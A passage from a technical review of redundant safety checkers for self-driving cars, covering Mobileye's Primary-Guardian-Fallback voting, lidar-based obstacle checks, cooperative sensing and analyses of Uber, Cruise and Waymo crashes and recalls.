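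Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing subsystems that vote, and argue that this reduces the data needed for validation from about a billion hours to about 100,000. If each subsystem fails with probability *p* in an hour and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3*p*². To keep this below one in a billion, *p* can be as high as about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. About 164,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that for one subsystem with 95 per cent confidence.

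The argument requires only approximate independence. Two subsystems may fail together more often than independence predicts, but by no more than a constant factor *c*. The joint failure probability is then at most about 3*cp*², and a larger *c* requires better subsystems and longer tests.

| Dependence factor *c* | Failure probability allowed per subsystem per hour | Failure-free hours to show it |
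|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 164,000 |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 million |
| 10,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 16 million |

The test provides almost no evidence about *c*. If two subsystems drive together for 164,000 hours and never fail, the result shows that they fail together less often than 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. But a single subsystem is allowed to fail at that rate, so the result is equally consistent with two subsystems that always fail together. The developer has to justify a low value of *c* in some other way, such as the fault injection described in the previous section.

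Mobileye similarly claims that validating separate channels takes tens of thousands of hours of data, instead of the hundreds of millions needed for a fused system. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that ISO 21448, the standard for hazards caused by the limits of a vehicle's intended functions, also discusses redundancy as a way to reduce testing. The standard's argument concerns redundant channels that each perform a function independently.

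### The Primary-Guardian-Fallback rule

When two channels disagree, there is no way to tell from the disagreement alone which is right. With three channels, a majority vote can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard for the vehicle ahead. But a vote may not work when three channels give three different estimates of the lane's position. This matters for a distance checker because the shape of the lane determines which vehicles are in the car's path.

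Mobileye's solution is Primary-Guardian-Fallback, or PGF, which its chief executive and chief technology officer present as Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. The rule works as follows:

1. The primary system proposes an answer, such as a trajectory or the position of the lane.
2. The guardian judges whether that answer is valid, without proposing one itself.
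3. If the guardian accepts the answer, the car uses it.
4. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the answer from the fallback system.

For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, radar the guardian and lidar the fallback. If camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, lidar must agree with one of them, so it decides the result.

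If each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the theorem bounds the combined system's failure probability at order ε². The proof only requires listing the ways the car can get a wrong answer.

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Probability if each fails with probability ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrongly accepts it | Not used | ε² |
| Wrong | Correctly rejects it | Wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |
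| Right | Wrongly rejects it | Wrong | ε²(1 − ε) |

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³. If each system fails in one hour out of 1,000, the combination fails in about three hours out of a million.

Every line of the proof multiplies the failure probabilities of two systems. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state independence as a condition of the theorem, so the theorem cannot show that a real camera, radar and lidar fail independently. If 5 per cent of the primary's failures came from an error that also made the guardian fail, the car would fail in about 50 hours out of a million from that error alone.

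The proof also shows that the primary, the guardian and the fallback must each be separate from the other two. If the guardian and the fallback share an error, the guardian can reject a good trajectory and hand control to a system that is wrong for the same reason. This separation is difficult in a car with only two sensing channels. The camera-radar-lidar example gets three by splitting the radar-lidar channel, but a guardian that uses only radar cannot read lane markings or traffic light colours.

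Mobileye uses PGF for only some kinds of error. According to Driving Vision News's report on Shashua's 2025 CES presentation, PGF handles rare and unpredictable errors, or "AI bugs", by ensuring that the system fails only if at least two subsystems do. The company uses the process in ISO 21448 for errors that engineers can reproduce on a test track and that pose an unreasonable risk. The presentation's example of such a risk is a baby lying on the road.

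This division is sensible because independence is more plausible for a temporary software error in one network than for a failure to detect an object that is small, low and missing from everyone's training data. But it also means that PGF's arithmetic does not cover the errors most likely to affect several systems at once, and the car's safety against those errors depends on whether engineers thought to test for them.

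### Why Mobileye trains the channels separately

An alternative is to feed data from all the sensors into one large network and train it to combine them. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that such a network may never learn to use one of the sensors properly, and support this with a small mathematical example.

The network has to learn whether the answer is +1 or −1. Radar and lidar each give the answer directly, but are wrong with probability ε. The camera is just as accurate, but the network has to discover that the camera's answer is the product of three separate inputs. This represents the greater difficulty of interpreting images.

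Suppose radar and lidar are each wrong in a fraction ε of cases. If engineers train a separate system for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error is of order ε². A single network trained on all the sensors at once soon learns to copy radar or lidar. After that, the camera can improve the result only in the rare cases where the copied sensor is wrong, so training does little to teach the network to interpret camera images. If learning the camera alone takes time *T*, the combined network stays at an error of ε for about *T*/ε, which is 1,000 times as long when ε is one in 1,000.

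The example is a good reason to train the channels separately. It also applies to end-to-end policies with several kinds of sensor, because a network that has lidar may still be unable to drive on it when the cameras fail. However, the example gives each sensor its own random errors, so it assumes the independence that a safety argument would have to establish.

Mobileye also has an end-to-end component, an extra output branch on its object-detection network that produces driving commands directly. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider it acceptable as a redundant component that fails often. The branch bypasses the planning software, so errors there don't affect it. But if the shared part of the network misses a pedestrian, both the object list and the direct commands may be wrong.

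### NVIDIA's second stack

It is harder to tell how separate the two stacks are in NVIDIA's design for the Mercedes S-Class, because IT-Online's report, covered in the opening section, does not specify which sensors each one uses.

The classical stack could have its own sensors, run its own detectors on shared sensors, or apply its own rules to objects detected by the end-to-end network. With its own detectors, it could find a lorry that the end-to-end network missed, even if the two shared sensors. A claim of "independent" safety checks is therefore of limited use until the manufacturer says which arrangement it means.

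### Checking for obstacles with lidar geometry

To prevent a frontal collision, a checker has to detect that something solid is ahead, but it doesn't have to tell whether the object is a van or a cow. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) therefore builds a checker from a simple lidar algorithm, following the same approach as the group's Perception Simplex.

The algorithm, called Depth Clustering, groups lidar points into obstacles by their geometry. It contains no neural network, so engineers can analyse when it will work. For the lidar in the team's simulator, it always detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x*, both in metres, if

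*y* ≥ 0.037*x* − 0.034

The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance, with farther obstacles needing to be taller. The obstacle must also be wider than the gap between neighbouring laser beams, and the beams must return from the first thing they hit. Very close obstacles require additional sensors. The algorithm may still detect smaller or more distant objects.

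The guarantee leads directly to a speed limit, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle. If *D* is that distance less a small margin, *a* the braking rate and *L* the delay before braking, the highest safe speed is

*v* = −*aL* + √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*)

The table applies this to stationary obstacles, with a 10 cm margin. Bansal and colleagues assume braking at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds. The last column uses the slower response from the RSS examples, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s².

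| Obstacle | Height | Certain detection within | Speed limit, fast response | Speed limit, slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person lying on the road | 0.3 m | 9.0 m | 11.5 m/s | 6.7 m/s |
| Rear of a saloon car | 0.75 m | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s | 11.1 m/s |
| Small child standing | 1.0 m | 27.9 m | 20.4 m/s | 13.1 m/s |
| Adult standing | 1.7 m | 46.9 m | 26.4 m/s | 17.4 m/s |

With the fast response, the car could drive at about 64 km/h and be certain of stopping for a stationary saloon. At 72 km/h it would need to detect the saloon 27 m away, which is beyond the guaranteed distance. The design therefore suits city streets better than motorways, though a lidar with more beams would extend the range.

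The safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those reported by the main driving software. If the main software has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the safety layer applies the emergency brake. If the missed obstacle poses no risk of collision, the safety layer reports it to the main software and lets the car continue. The safety layer can also suggest which parts of a camera image the main software should process first.

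Bansal and colleagues' safety layer differs from the checks in earlier sections because it looks for faults in perception as well as dangerous actions. It may brake for a missed obstacle even if the policy's planned path would have avoided it. Chow and colleagues' Certified Control checks the proposed action against sensor data, so it should intervene only if the fault affects the action. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but point out that their layer works in parallel with perception and can report a fault before planning is complete.

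The team tested the design with Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. They compared Apollo alone, the combined system, a version in which Apollo crashed at the start and the safety layer braked at once, and a version with injected detection faults. They report that the system's limits were predictable and that it behaved safely within them. But an injected fault forces the main software to miss an object while the lidar algorithm keeps working. The test shows that the safety layer can stop the car in such a case, but it doesn't measure how often both would miss the same object.

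The design gives the checker separate algorithms but doesn't require a second lidar. If the main software uses the same lidar, a broken sensor affects both layers. In the tests, both layers also ran on the same computer, and the team left isolating them for later work.

Fog is a common cause of failure that the design addresses directly. Lidar range falls in proportion to how strongly the air weakens the beam, by a factor of about 10 in haze and 100 in dense fog. With the fast response, a lidar that reaches 100 m in clear air would reach 10 m in haze, for a speed limit of 12 m/s, and 1 m in dense fog, for a limit of 3.6 m/s. When visibility is too poor even for slow driving, the safety layer signals the main software to find a safe place to stop. The calculation requires an accurate measurement of current visibility, which Bansal and colleagues also leave for later work.

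### Switching between learned and simpler perception

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) runs AI perception models on its main path and uses a voter so that no single model can cause a failure. A separate path uses simpler algorithms without AI. When something goes wrong, the system first tries to recover within the AI path, then falls back on the simpler one.

The two levels deal with different failures. A vote can overrule one model that fails to detect a pedestrian, but models that learned from similar images may all miss the same pedestrian. The simpler path can then help, as long as the car continuously compares it with the AI path. If the car made this comparison only when the AI models disagreed, it would miss a mistake that all of them shared.

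*The Safety Shell* (2023) describes another architecture that arbitrates among several driving channels. It deals with functional insufficiencies, where a component works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that cannot recognise an overturned lorry. The component raises no error, so the arbiter has to infer the problem from what the channels report about the road.

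### Sensors outside the car

A van parked beside a crossing can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) gets the missing information from roadside units and other vehicles, and gives it only to the component that selects the trajectory. The learned planner still uses the car's own four cameras.

They leave the planner alone because it learns by imitating an expert driver who rarely brakes for something the car cannot see. In the training data for V2Xverse, a benchmark for driving with shared information, the expert braked for 7,158 identifiable causes. The car could see 97.7 per cent of them, and none was a road user ahead that only a roadside unit could see.

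The planner produces a set of candidate trajectories and marks its preferred one. A separate network predicts where each road user might go, using detections from all the sources. Among the candidates with a high enough probability of avoiding a collision, the selector then picks the one closest to the planner's choice. The candidates always include a stopping trajectory.

To calculate this probability, the selector multiplies one factor for each road user:

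(1 − *e*) + *e* × (probability that the road user takes a path the candidate avoids)

where *e* is the probability that the road user exists. Suppose a roadside unit reports a van behind a building with *e* at 0.9, and the network gives it a 70 per cent chance of pulling out and a 30 per cent chance of waiting. If the planner's choice would hit the van only when it pulls out, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37. A slower trajectory that avoids the van in both cases has a factor of 1, so the selector would prefer it.

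Multiplying the factors assumes that road users behave independently, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. The selector also tolerates far more risk than RSS does. At its threshold, the observed collision risk was about 20 per cent for test trajectories that the car kept following at constant speed. The selector retests the candidates at the next step, so the car will often have time to switch to another trajectory. It treats walking pedestrians more cautiously, assuming that they definitely exist and may keep their current speed and direction.

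On 85 simulated routes in the V2Xverse benchmark, the planner alone had a driving score of 57.6. Adding the selector with only the car's own detections raised the score to 62.9, and adding detections from roadside units raised it to 70.7. The extra sensing therefore added more than the selection rule did on its own, though the routes probably favour the extra sensing because the benchmark was designed to test shared information.

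Li and colleagues also ran 72 scenarios in which they could remove pedestrians from the car's own sensors while the roadside units still detected them.

| System | Scenarios with a collision, pedestrians visible to the car | Scenarios with a collision, pedestrians removed |
|---|---|---|
| CoSel | 17 | 19 |
| CoDriving, which feeds shared data into the planner | 19 | 32 |

With the pedestrians removed from the car's sensors, the planner alone collided in 50 scenarios. This test is the most direct evidence so far that separate sensing can protect a car when its own sensors miss a pedestrian, but it favours separate sensing because the pedestrians remain visible from the roadside. CoSel also crashed in 17 scenarios when the car's own sensors worked, so it had problems other than missing pedestrians.

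The selector still depends partly on the planner, because it uses the planner's detections and its estimate of solid lane lines, and chooses from the planner's candidates. When a roadside detection is close to one of the car's own, the system merges them and keeps the prediction for the car's detection, so outside information may help less when the car has measured an object's speed wrongly. On a street without roadside units or connected vehicles, the selector has only the car's detections, and any object they miss is left out of its risk estimate.

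### The price in false stops

Each additional channel can report objects that do not exist. The effect of these false reports depends on how many channels must agree before the car brakes. The table assumes that in any hour each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a real hazard and the same chance of reporting a nonexistent object, and that all these errors are independent.

| Channels | The car brakes if | Missed hazards per million hours | False stops per million hours |
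|---|---|---|---|
| One | It reports an obstacle | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two | Either reports one | 1 | 1,999 |
| Two | Both report one | 1,999 | 1 |
| Three | Any reports one | 0.001 | 2,997 |
| Three | At least two report one | 3 | 3 |

Braking whenever any channel raises an alarm makes misses very rare, but the vehicle then makes every channel's false stops. Requiring two channels to agree avoids this, which may justify the cost of a third channel.

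Mobileye plans to deploy about 100 robotaxis in a large American city from 2027 and to expand to about 17,000 over five years, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026). If each of the 17,000 drove ten hours a day and braked whenever any of its three channels raised an alarm, the fleet would make about 510 false stops a day. If braking required two of the three channels to agree, the fleet would make one false stop every two days.

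Common causes strengthen the case for voting. If 1 per cent of each channel's misses came from a cause that made all three miss, the fleet would miss another 10 hazards per million hours under either rule. The total would be about 10 with braking on any alarm and about 13 with voting, so braking on any alarm would produce 1,000 times as many false stops for little extra protection. But false detections can also have common causes. A cloud of exhaust or a plastic bag might look solid to both camera and lidar, and voting would not prevent the false stop.

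Bansal and colleagues let the lidar algorithm trigger emergency braking on its own. They regard a false stop as a loss of performance rather than a safety problem, which overlooks the risk of a rear-end crash. They do limit stops by ignoring obstacles that the car cannot hit, and they cite tests in severe weather in which false lidar returns appeared within about 30 cm of the sensor.

A designer could also have the car brake gently when one channel reports an obstacle and hard when a second confirms it. This would reduce the risk of being hit from behind, but the car would need more distance to stop when the obstacle was real. At 20 m/s, if confirmation took half a second and the car meanwhile braked at 2 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², it would need about 7 m more to stop.

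### What separate sensors still have in common

All the sensors on a car have nearly the same viewpoint, so a building or a parked van can block cameras, radar and lidar together. Only slower driving or sensors located away from the car will help. In PGF, the primary, guardian and fallback might all treat an empty-looking crossing as clear because none of them can detect what is behind the van.

Sensors also need calibration, which gives the software each sensor's position and direction. If the direction is wrong by one degree, an object 100 m ahead appears about 1.7 m to the side of its true position, or roughly half a lane. If engineers calibrate each sensor separately, the channels will show the object in different places, which may reveal the mistake. If they align the radar with the cameras, an error in the cameras' direction will shift the object by the same amount in both channels.

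Two sensing channels can make the same error if they share a map. Mobileye lists its crowd-sourced map, alongside its separate sensing channels, as a way to improve perception. Suppose roadworks have moved a lane by 2 m and both channels use the old map to decide which vehicles are in the car's path. Both may place a stopped lorry in the next lane, even though each has measured its position correctly, and both copies of RSS will then permit the car to continue. The two copies would also share any mistake in the braking and response-time settings.

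Networks with different sensors can still learn from the same labels. Mobileye's slides describe an automatic labelling system that uses expensive sensors, later parts of the recording and a large network trained for the purpose. They also describe a "teacher" network from which engineers derive smaller networks for different products. If the labelling system treats a person crouching beside a car as part of the car, a camera network and a lidar network can both learn that mistake. To check for such mistakes, engineers would need people to label a sample of the recordings without seeing the automatic labels, and the sample would need to include enough of the rare scenes in which the mistakes matter.

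## What crashes and recalls show

Most evidence about driving checkers comes from simulators, where researchers know the position of every object. Documents about real crashes are less complete, but they often record what the perception system detected and how the car responded. Researchers can use these facts to judge whether a rule-based check on the same data would have flagged a problem, and whether a check with its own sensors would have done better.

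The main documents are accident investigations and recall filings. A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle or its software in the US files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update to cars the company owns.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's data and published a timeline. The SUV was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), the same speed as in the earlier examples. The distances in the table are approximate, calculated from the recorded speeds.

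| Time before impact | Distance | Reported as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 75 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 74 to 52 m | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
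| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected her from 110 m away, but the software kept changing her classification. Each change discarded her tracking history, so the software could not use her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. She walked roughly 9 m across the road in the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, but the software did not predict a collision until the last 1.2 seconds.

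A distance rule using this output would have allowed normal driving for most of the approach. RSS sets no limit when the sideways gap is wide enough, and the software placed her outside the SUV's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. At that point, RSS would have required about 66 m for a stationary object, and only 28 m remained. Braking immediately at 8 m/s² would have stopped the SUV in 24 m. With a half-second response time, the same braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 10 m/s, unless slowing the SUV gave her time to get clear.

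Even this may be too favourable to the checker. Uber's planner treated the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right. A checker that tested the planned path and also classified her as stationary might have approved it.

A checker with its own tracking software could have done much better with the same lidar data, just by linking an object's successive positions whatever class the main software gave it. Uber changed its own software to do this after the crash. In the company's simulation of the accident, a version from September 2018 identified the pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

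### The braking that Uber suppressed

Uber's software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake hard. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the acceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard, calculated another path or waited for the operator to take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

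If a collision was still avoidable after that second, the software would brake up to its limits. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

Braking at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph (8 to 9 m/s). Removing the one-second delay alone would not have achieved this, because braking that builds at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking for crash mitigation and raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

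### The disabled Volvo system

The SUV came from the factory with City Safety, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking system, which used its own radar and camera. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars operated on the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritise conflicting braking commands.

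Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded in 20 versions of the crash, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and direction. The simulated system detected her at 50 m, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. With no response from the driver, the SUV avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The SUV could avoid her without stopping, because slowing down gave her enough time to walk out of its path.

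The simulations are much better evidence than a guess about what another system might have done, but they assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the real pedestrian wore a dark coat at night. According to the NTSB, City Safety's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, and the SUV was travelling at 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact, so the crash was at the very edge of the system's range. Volvo also had an interest in showing that its product would have worked.

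The NTSB concluded that switching off City Safety without replacing its full capabilities removed a layer of redundancy. Uber later kept City Safety on, changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. The problems that had led to disabling it were therefore engineering problems that the companies could solve.

Uber had relied on the human operator to compensate for both the suppressed braking and the missing Volvo system. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the SUV was moving, so both safeguards lost their backup. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one.

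### Cruise and the articulated bus, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. It hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries.

The car's perception had identified both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software wrongly inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would move with it. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. A January software release had introduced the fault, and Cruise corrected it in all 300 affected cars two days after the crash.

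RSS would probably have intervened, because it accounts for the possibility that the vehicle ahead brakes hard. With the settings from the earlier examples, two vehicles travelling at 5 m/s need a gap of 6.6 m, which rises to 8.2 m once the front one has stopped. The checker would have started braking as the gap became unsafe, whatever the prediction for the front section.

This depends on the checker receiving the measured speed of the rear section. If the perception system had already adjusted that speed to match the inferred movement of the front section, the checker would have received the same wrong number. Cruise describes a prediction error, which makes it more likely that the checker would have received the measured speed. A separate radar could have given the checker an independent measurement of how fast the car was closing on the rear of the bus.

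### Cruise and the pedestrian, October 2023

Cruise's more serious crash happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the crash, and Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted version of its report. Koopman (2024) combined the report's timelines into one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

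| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | Pedestrian enters the crossing; Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; its speed is about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 s | Cruise car loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 s | She lands in its lane, 6.6 m ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.41 s | Its "collision checker" predicts a collision |
| −0.25 s | It sends steering and braking commands |
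| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 s | It comes to a final stop |

The timing of Cruise's collision checker is public, which is rare for an onboard check. It predicted the collision 0.37 seconds after the pedestrian landed in the lane, and the braking command followed 0.16 seconds later. Exponent calculated that a braking command at −0.78 seconds would have avoided contact. An RSS checker with the half-second response time from the earlier examples would have started braking at −0.28 seconds, almost exactly when the car did.

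A different rule could have triggered much earlier, from correct perception data. The car was tracking the pedestrian as she crossed its lane, but it kept accelerating because its learned prediction model predicted that she would be clear in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crossing. The TransFuser v6 guard described earlier has a rule to yield to pedestrians in the crossing area. If such a rule had held the Cruise car at 5.5 mph from the moment she entered the crossing, the car would have been roughly 25 m further back when she landed in its lane.

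Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision. It also said that the car might not have avoided it even by reacting when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have braked as late as 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact and still avoided the collision.

### The wrong manoeuvre after the crash

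The dragging happened because the fallback failed. Cruise's software had a collision detection subsystem that determined whether the car would stay stopped after an impact or pull out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the subsystem misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

Exponent traced this mistake to the tracking error. Parts of the car blocked its lidar's view of the area near the front bumper, and the software's estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong when the car hit her. A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

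Simplex designs rely on a fallback that is more dependable than the controller it replaces. Here the fallback used the same object track and map as the rest of the software, so it had no better estimate of where the pedestrian was. A simple rule could have prevented the dragging even without her exact position. After any contact with something that might be a person, the car would stay still until someone had checked. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's approval to move. It moved 0.05 seconds after stopping, before anyone had connected to it.

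The car eventually stopped because of wheel sensors that did not depend on the camera or lidar. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. The sensors registered this mismatch even though perception had lost her, and the software entered a degraded state that ended the manoeuvre. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. But detection took about four seconds, and the car took another three to stop.

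Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said the update would have kept the car where it was. It estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA had also received two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crossings, which suggests that a check on crossings might have been useful more often than that.

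### Two Waymo cars and one pickup

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says its software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. Waymo also reports that both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

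As with the bus, a rule that used the pickup's measured position and speed would probably have rejected the Waymo car's planned trajectory. The pickup was partly in the car's lane, so a following distance applied whichever way the pickup was facing. But the rule would have failed if it used the pickup's predicted path to decide whether the pickup was in the way. SafetyNet's collision check, for example, tests trajectories against other vehicles' predicted positions.

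Waymo calls the towing arrangement exceptionally rare. Both cars ran software with the same fault and met the same unusual object. If each car had failed at random, a second collision minutes later would have been extremely unlikely. This kind of shared failure is the simplest case of the problem Eckhardt and Lee described. Two copies of the same predictor in one car would have given no protection.

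### A utility pole and a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a collision. The car's perception system had to give the pole a low "damage score", and its map had to show no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, with no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

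Waymo does not explain what the damage score is for. It is plausibly meant to stop the car from braking for things it can safely hit, such as a plastic bag. If so, a measure against needless braking disabled a safeguard against real obstacles, as in Tempe.

A checker that used the same damage score would have approved the manoeuvre, but one that treated every solid object in the path as an obstacle would have stopped the car. The lidar-based safety layer described in the previous section should detect something as tall as a utility pole from well beyond a slow car's stopping distance, and it does not need to estimate collision damage.

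The blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without difficulty, and that it crashed because it was pulling over and there was a pole in the supposed pullover area. The post also raises the question of how a low score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road testing. Perhaps the map usually hid the mistake. Where the map had a hard road edge, the car would have kept away from the pole regardless of the pole's score, so tests on well-mapped streets would not have revealed the error. Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

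### Gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with gates or chains across the road. Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the objects or responded to them, but does not give the number of collisions for each cause.

A rule using the same data could have helped only where perception had reported the barrier. Preventing the other collisions would have required separate detection, and even that may fail for chains. The lidar guarantee in the previous section applies to obstacles of a certain height, but a chain hanging across a road has open space below it. If only the chain's thickness counts, say 2 cm, the formula guarantees detection only within about 1.5 m. A camera might detect the chain sooner, and a map could mark a private entrance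 as closed. Waymo says its November 2024 software release significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions.

### School buses and closed motorways

Waymo's newer recalls include faults that no distance rule would catch. In autumn 2025, some of its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had estimated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way. Waymo reports no collisions but knows of 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

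The feature for making way did not cause this behaviour until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. An explicit rule to stay put while the stop arm is extended could have caught the mistake using information the car already had, and the rule would have remained valid after the update. Waymo said in 2025 that its validation layer enforces traffic laws, but it has not disclosed whether that layer was active in the affected cars or what it did when they set off.

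In April and May 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly entered motorway construction zones. In Phoenix, one drove past ramp closure signs on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted motorway driving and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles.

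An empty closed lane counts as safe under RSS or the Safety Force Field until the car comes close to a worker or a machine. A lidar checker would detect the cones, but the cars could drive between them. The most useful independent information would come from outside the car, such as a list of planned closures. Waymo's remedy includes better recognition of construction zones and operational changes to keep cars out of planned ones. The cars now also slow down when they detect that they might be in a construction zone.

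### Limits of the public record

These cases cannot show how often checkers work, because companies file recall reports about faults and rarely about successful interventions. The wheel-speed response in San Francisco limited the harm but did not prevent the crash, and the Volvo result comes from a simulation. Neither is comparable to the F-16 rescue in the opening section, where a separate system demonstrably prevented a crash.

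The selection also distorts the mix of causes in public crash records. A checker that removes planning errors raises the share of the remaining crashes that begin with perception errors. The mix is therefore weak evidence about *s*, the share of unsafe proposals that shared perception hides from the checker, unless one also knows how good the checker was.

Developers disclose few of the necessary details. Exponent's published analysis contains many blank pages. In their filings on the bus, the pickup, the pole and the gates, Cruise and Waymo entered "NR" (not reported) in the field for the defect's cause, although they described the fault elsewhere.

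The companies also have a reason to describe events favorably. In a 2022 filing about a car that stopped to avoid a speeding vehicle, Cruise wrote that the car had chosen the option "with the least potential for a serious collision". After the October 2023 crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play the full video at those meetings but did not point out the dragging, and some officials may not have seen it because of connection problems.

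The table groups the cases by the layer that failed first. Apart from Volvo's simulations, the judgements in the last two columns are inferences from the published facts.

| Layer that failed | Case | Would a check on the same data have objected? | Would separate sensing have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: class and tracking | Uber, Tempe | Only in the last 1.5 seconds | Probably; Volvo's simulations avoided 17 of 20 collisions |
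| Perception: damage score, with a map error | Waymo, utility pole | Only if it ignored the damage score | Yes, if it treated any solid object as an obstacle |
| Perception or planning | Waymo, gates and chains | Only where perception had reported the barrier | Probably for gates, less certain for chains |
| Perception or planning | Waymo, construction zones | A distance rule would not | Yes, with closure information from outside the car |
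| Prediction | Cruise, articulated bus | Probably, if it used the measured speed | Probably |
| Prediction | Waymo, towed pickup | Probably, if it used the measured position and speed | Probably |
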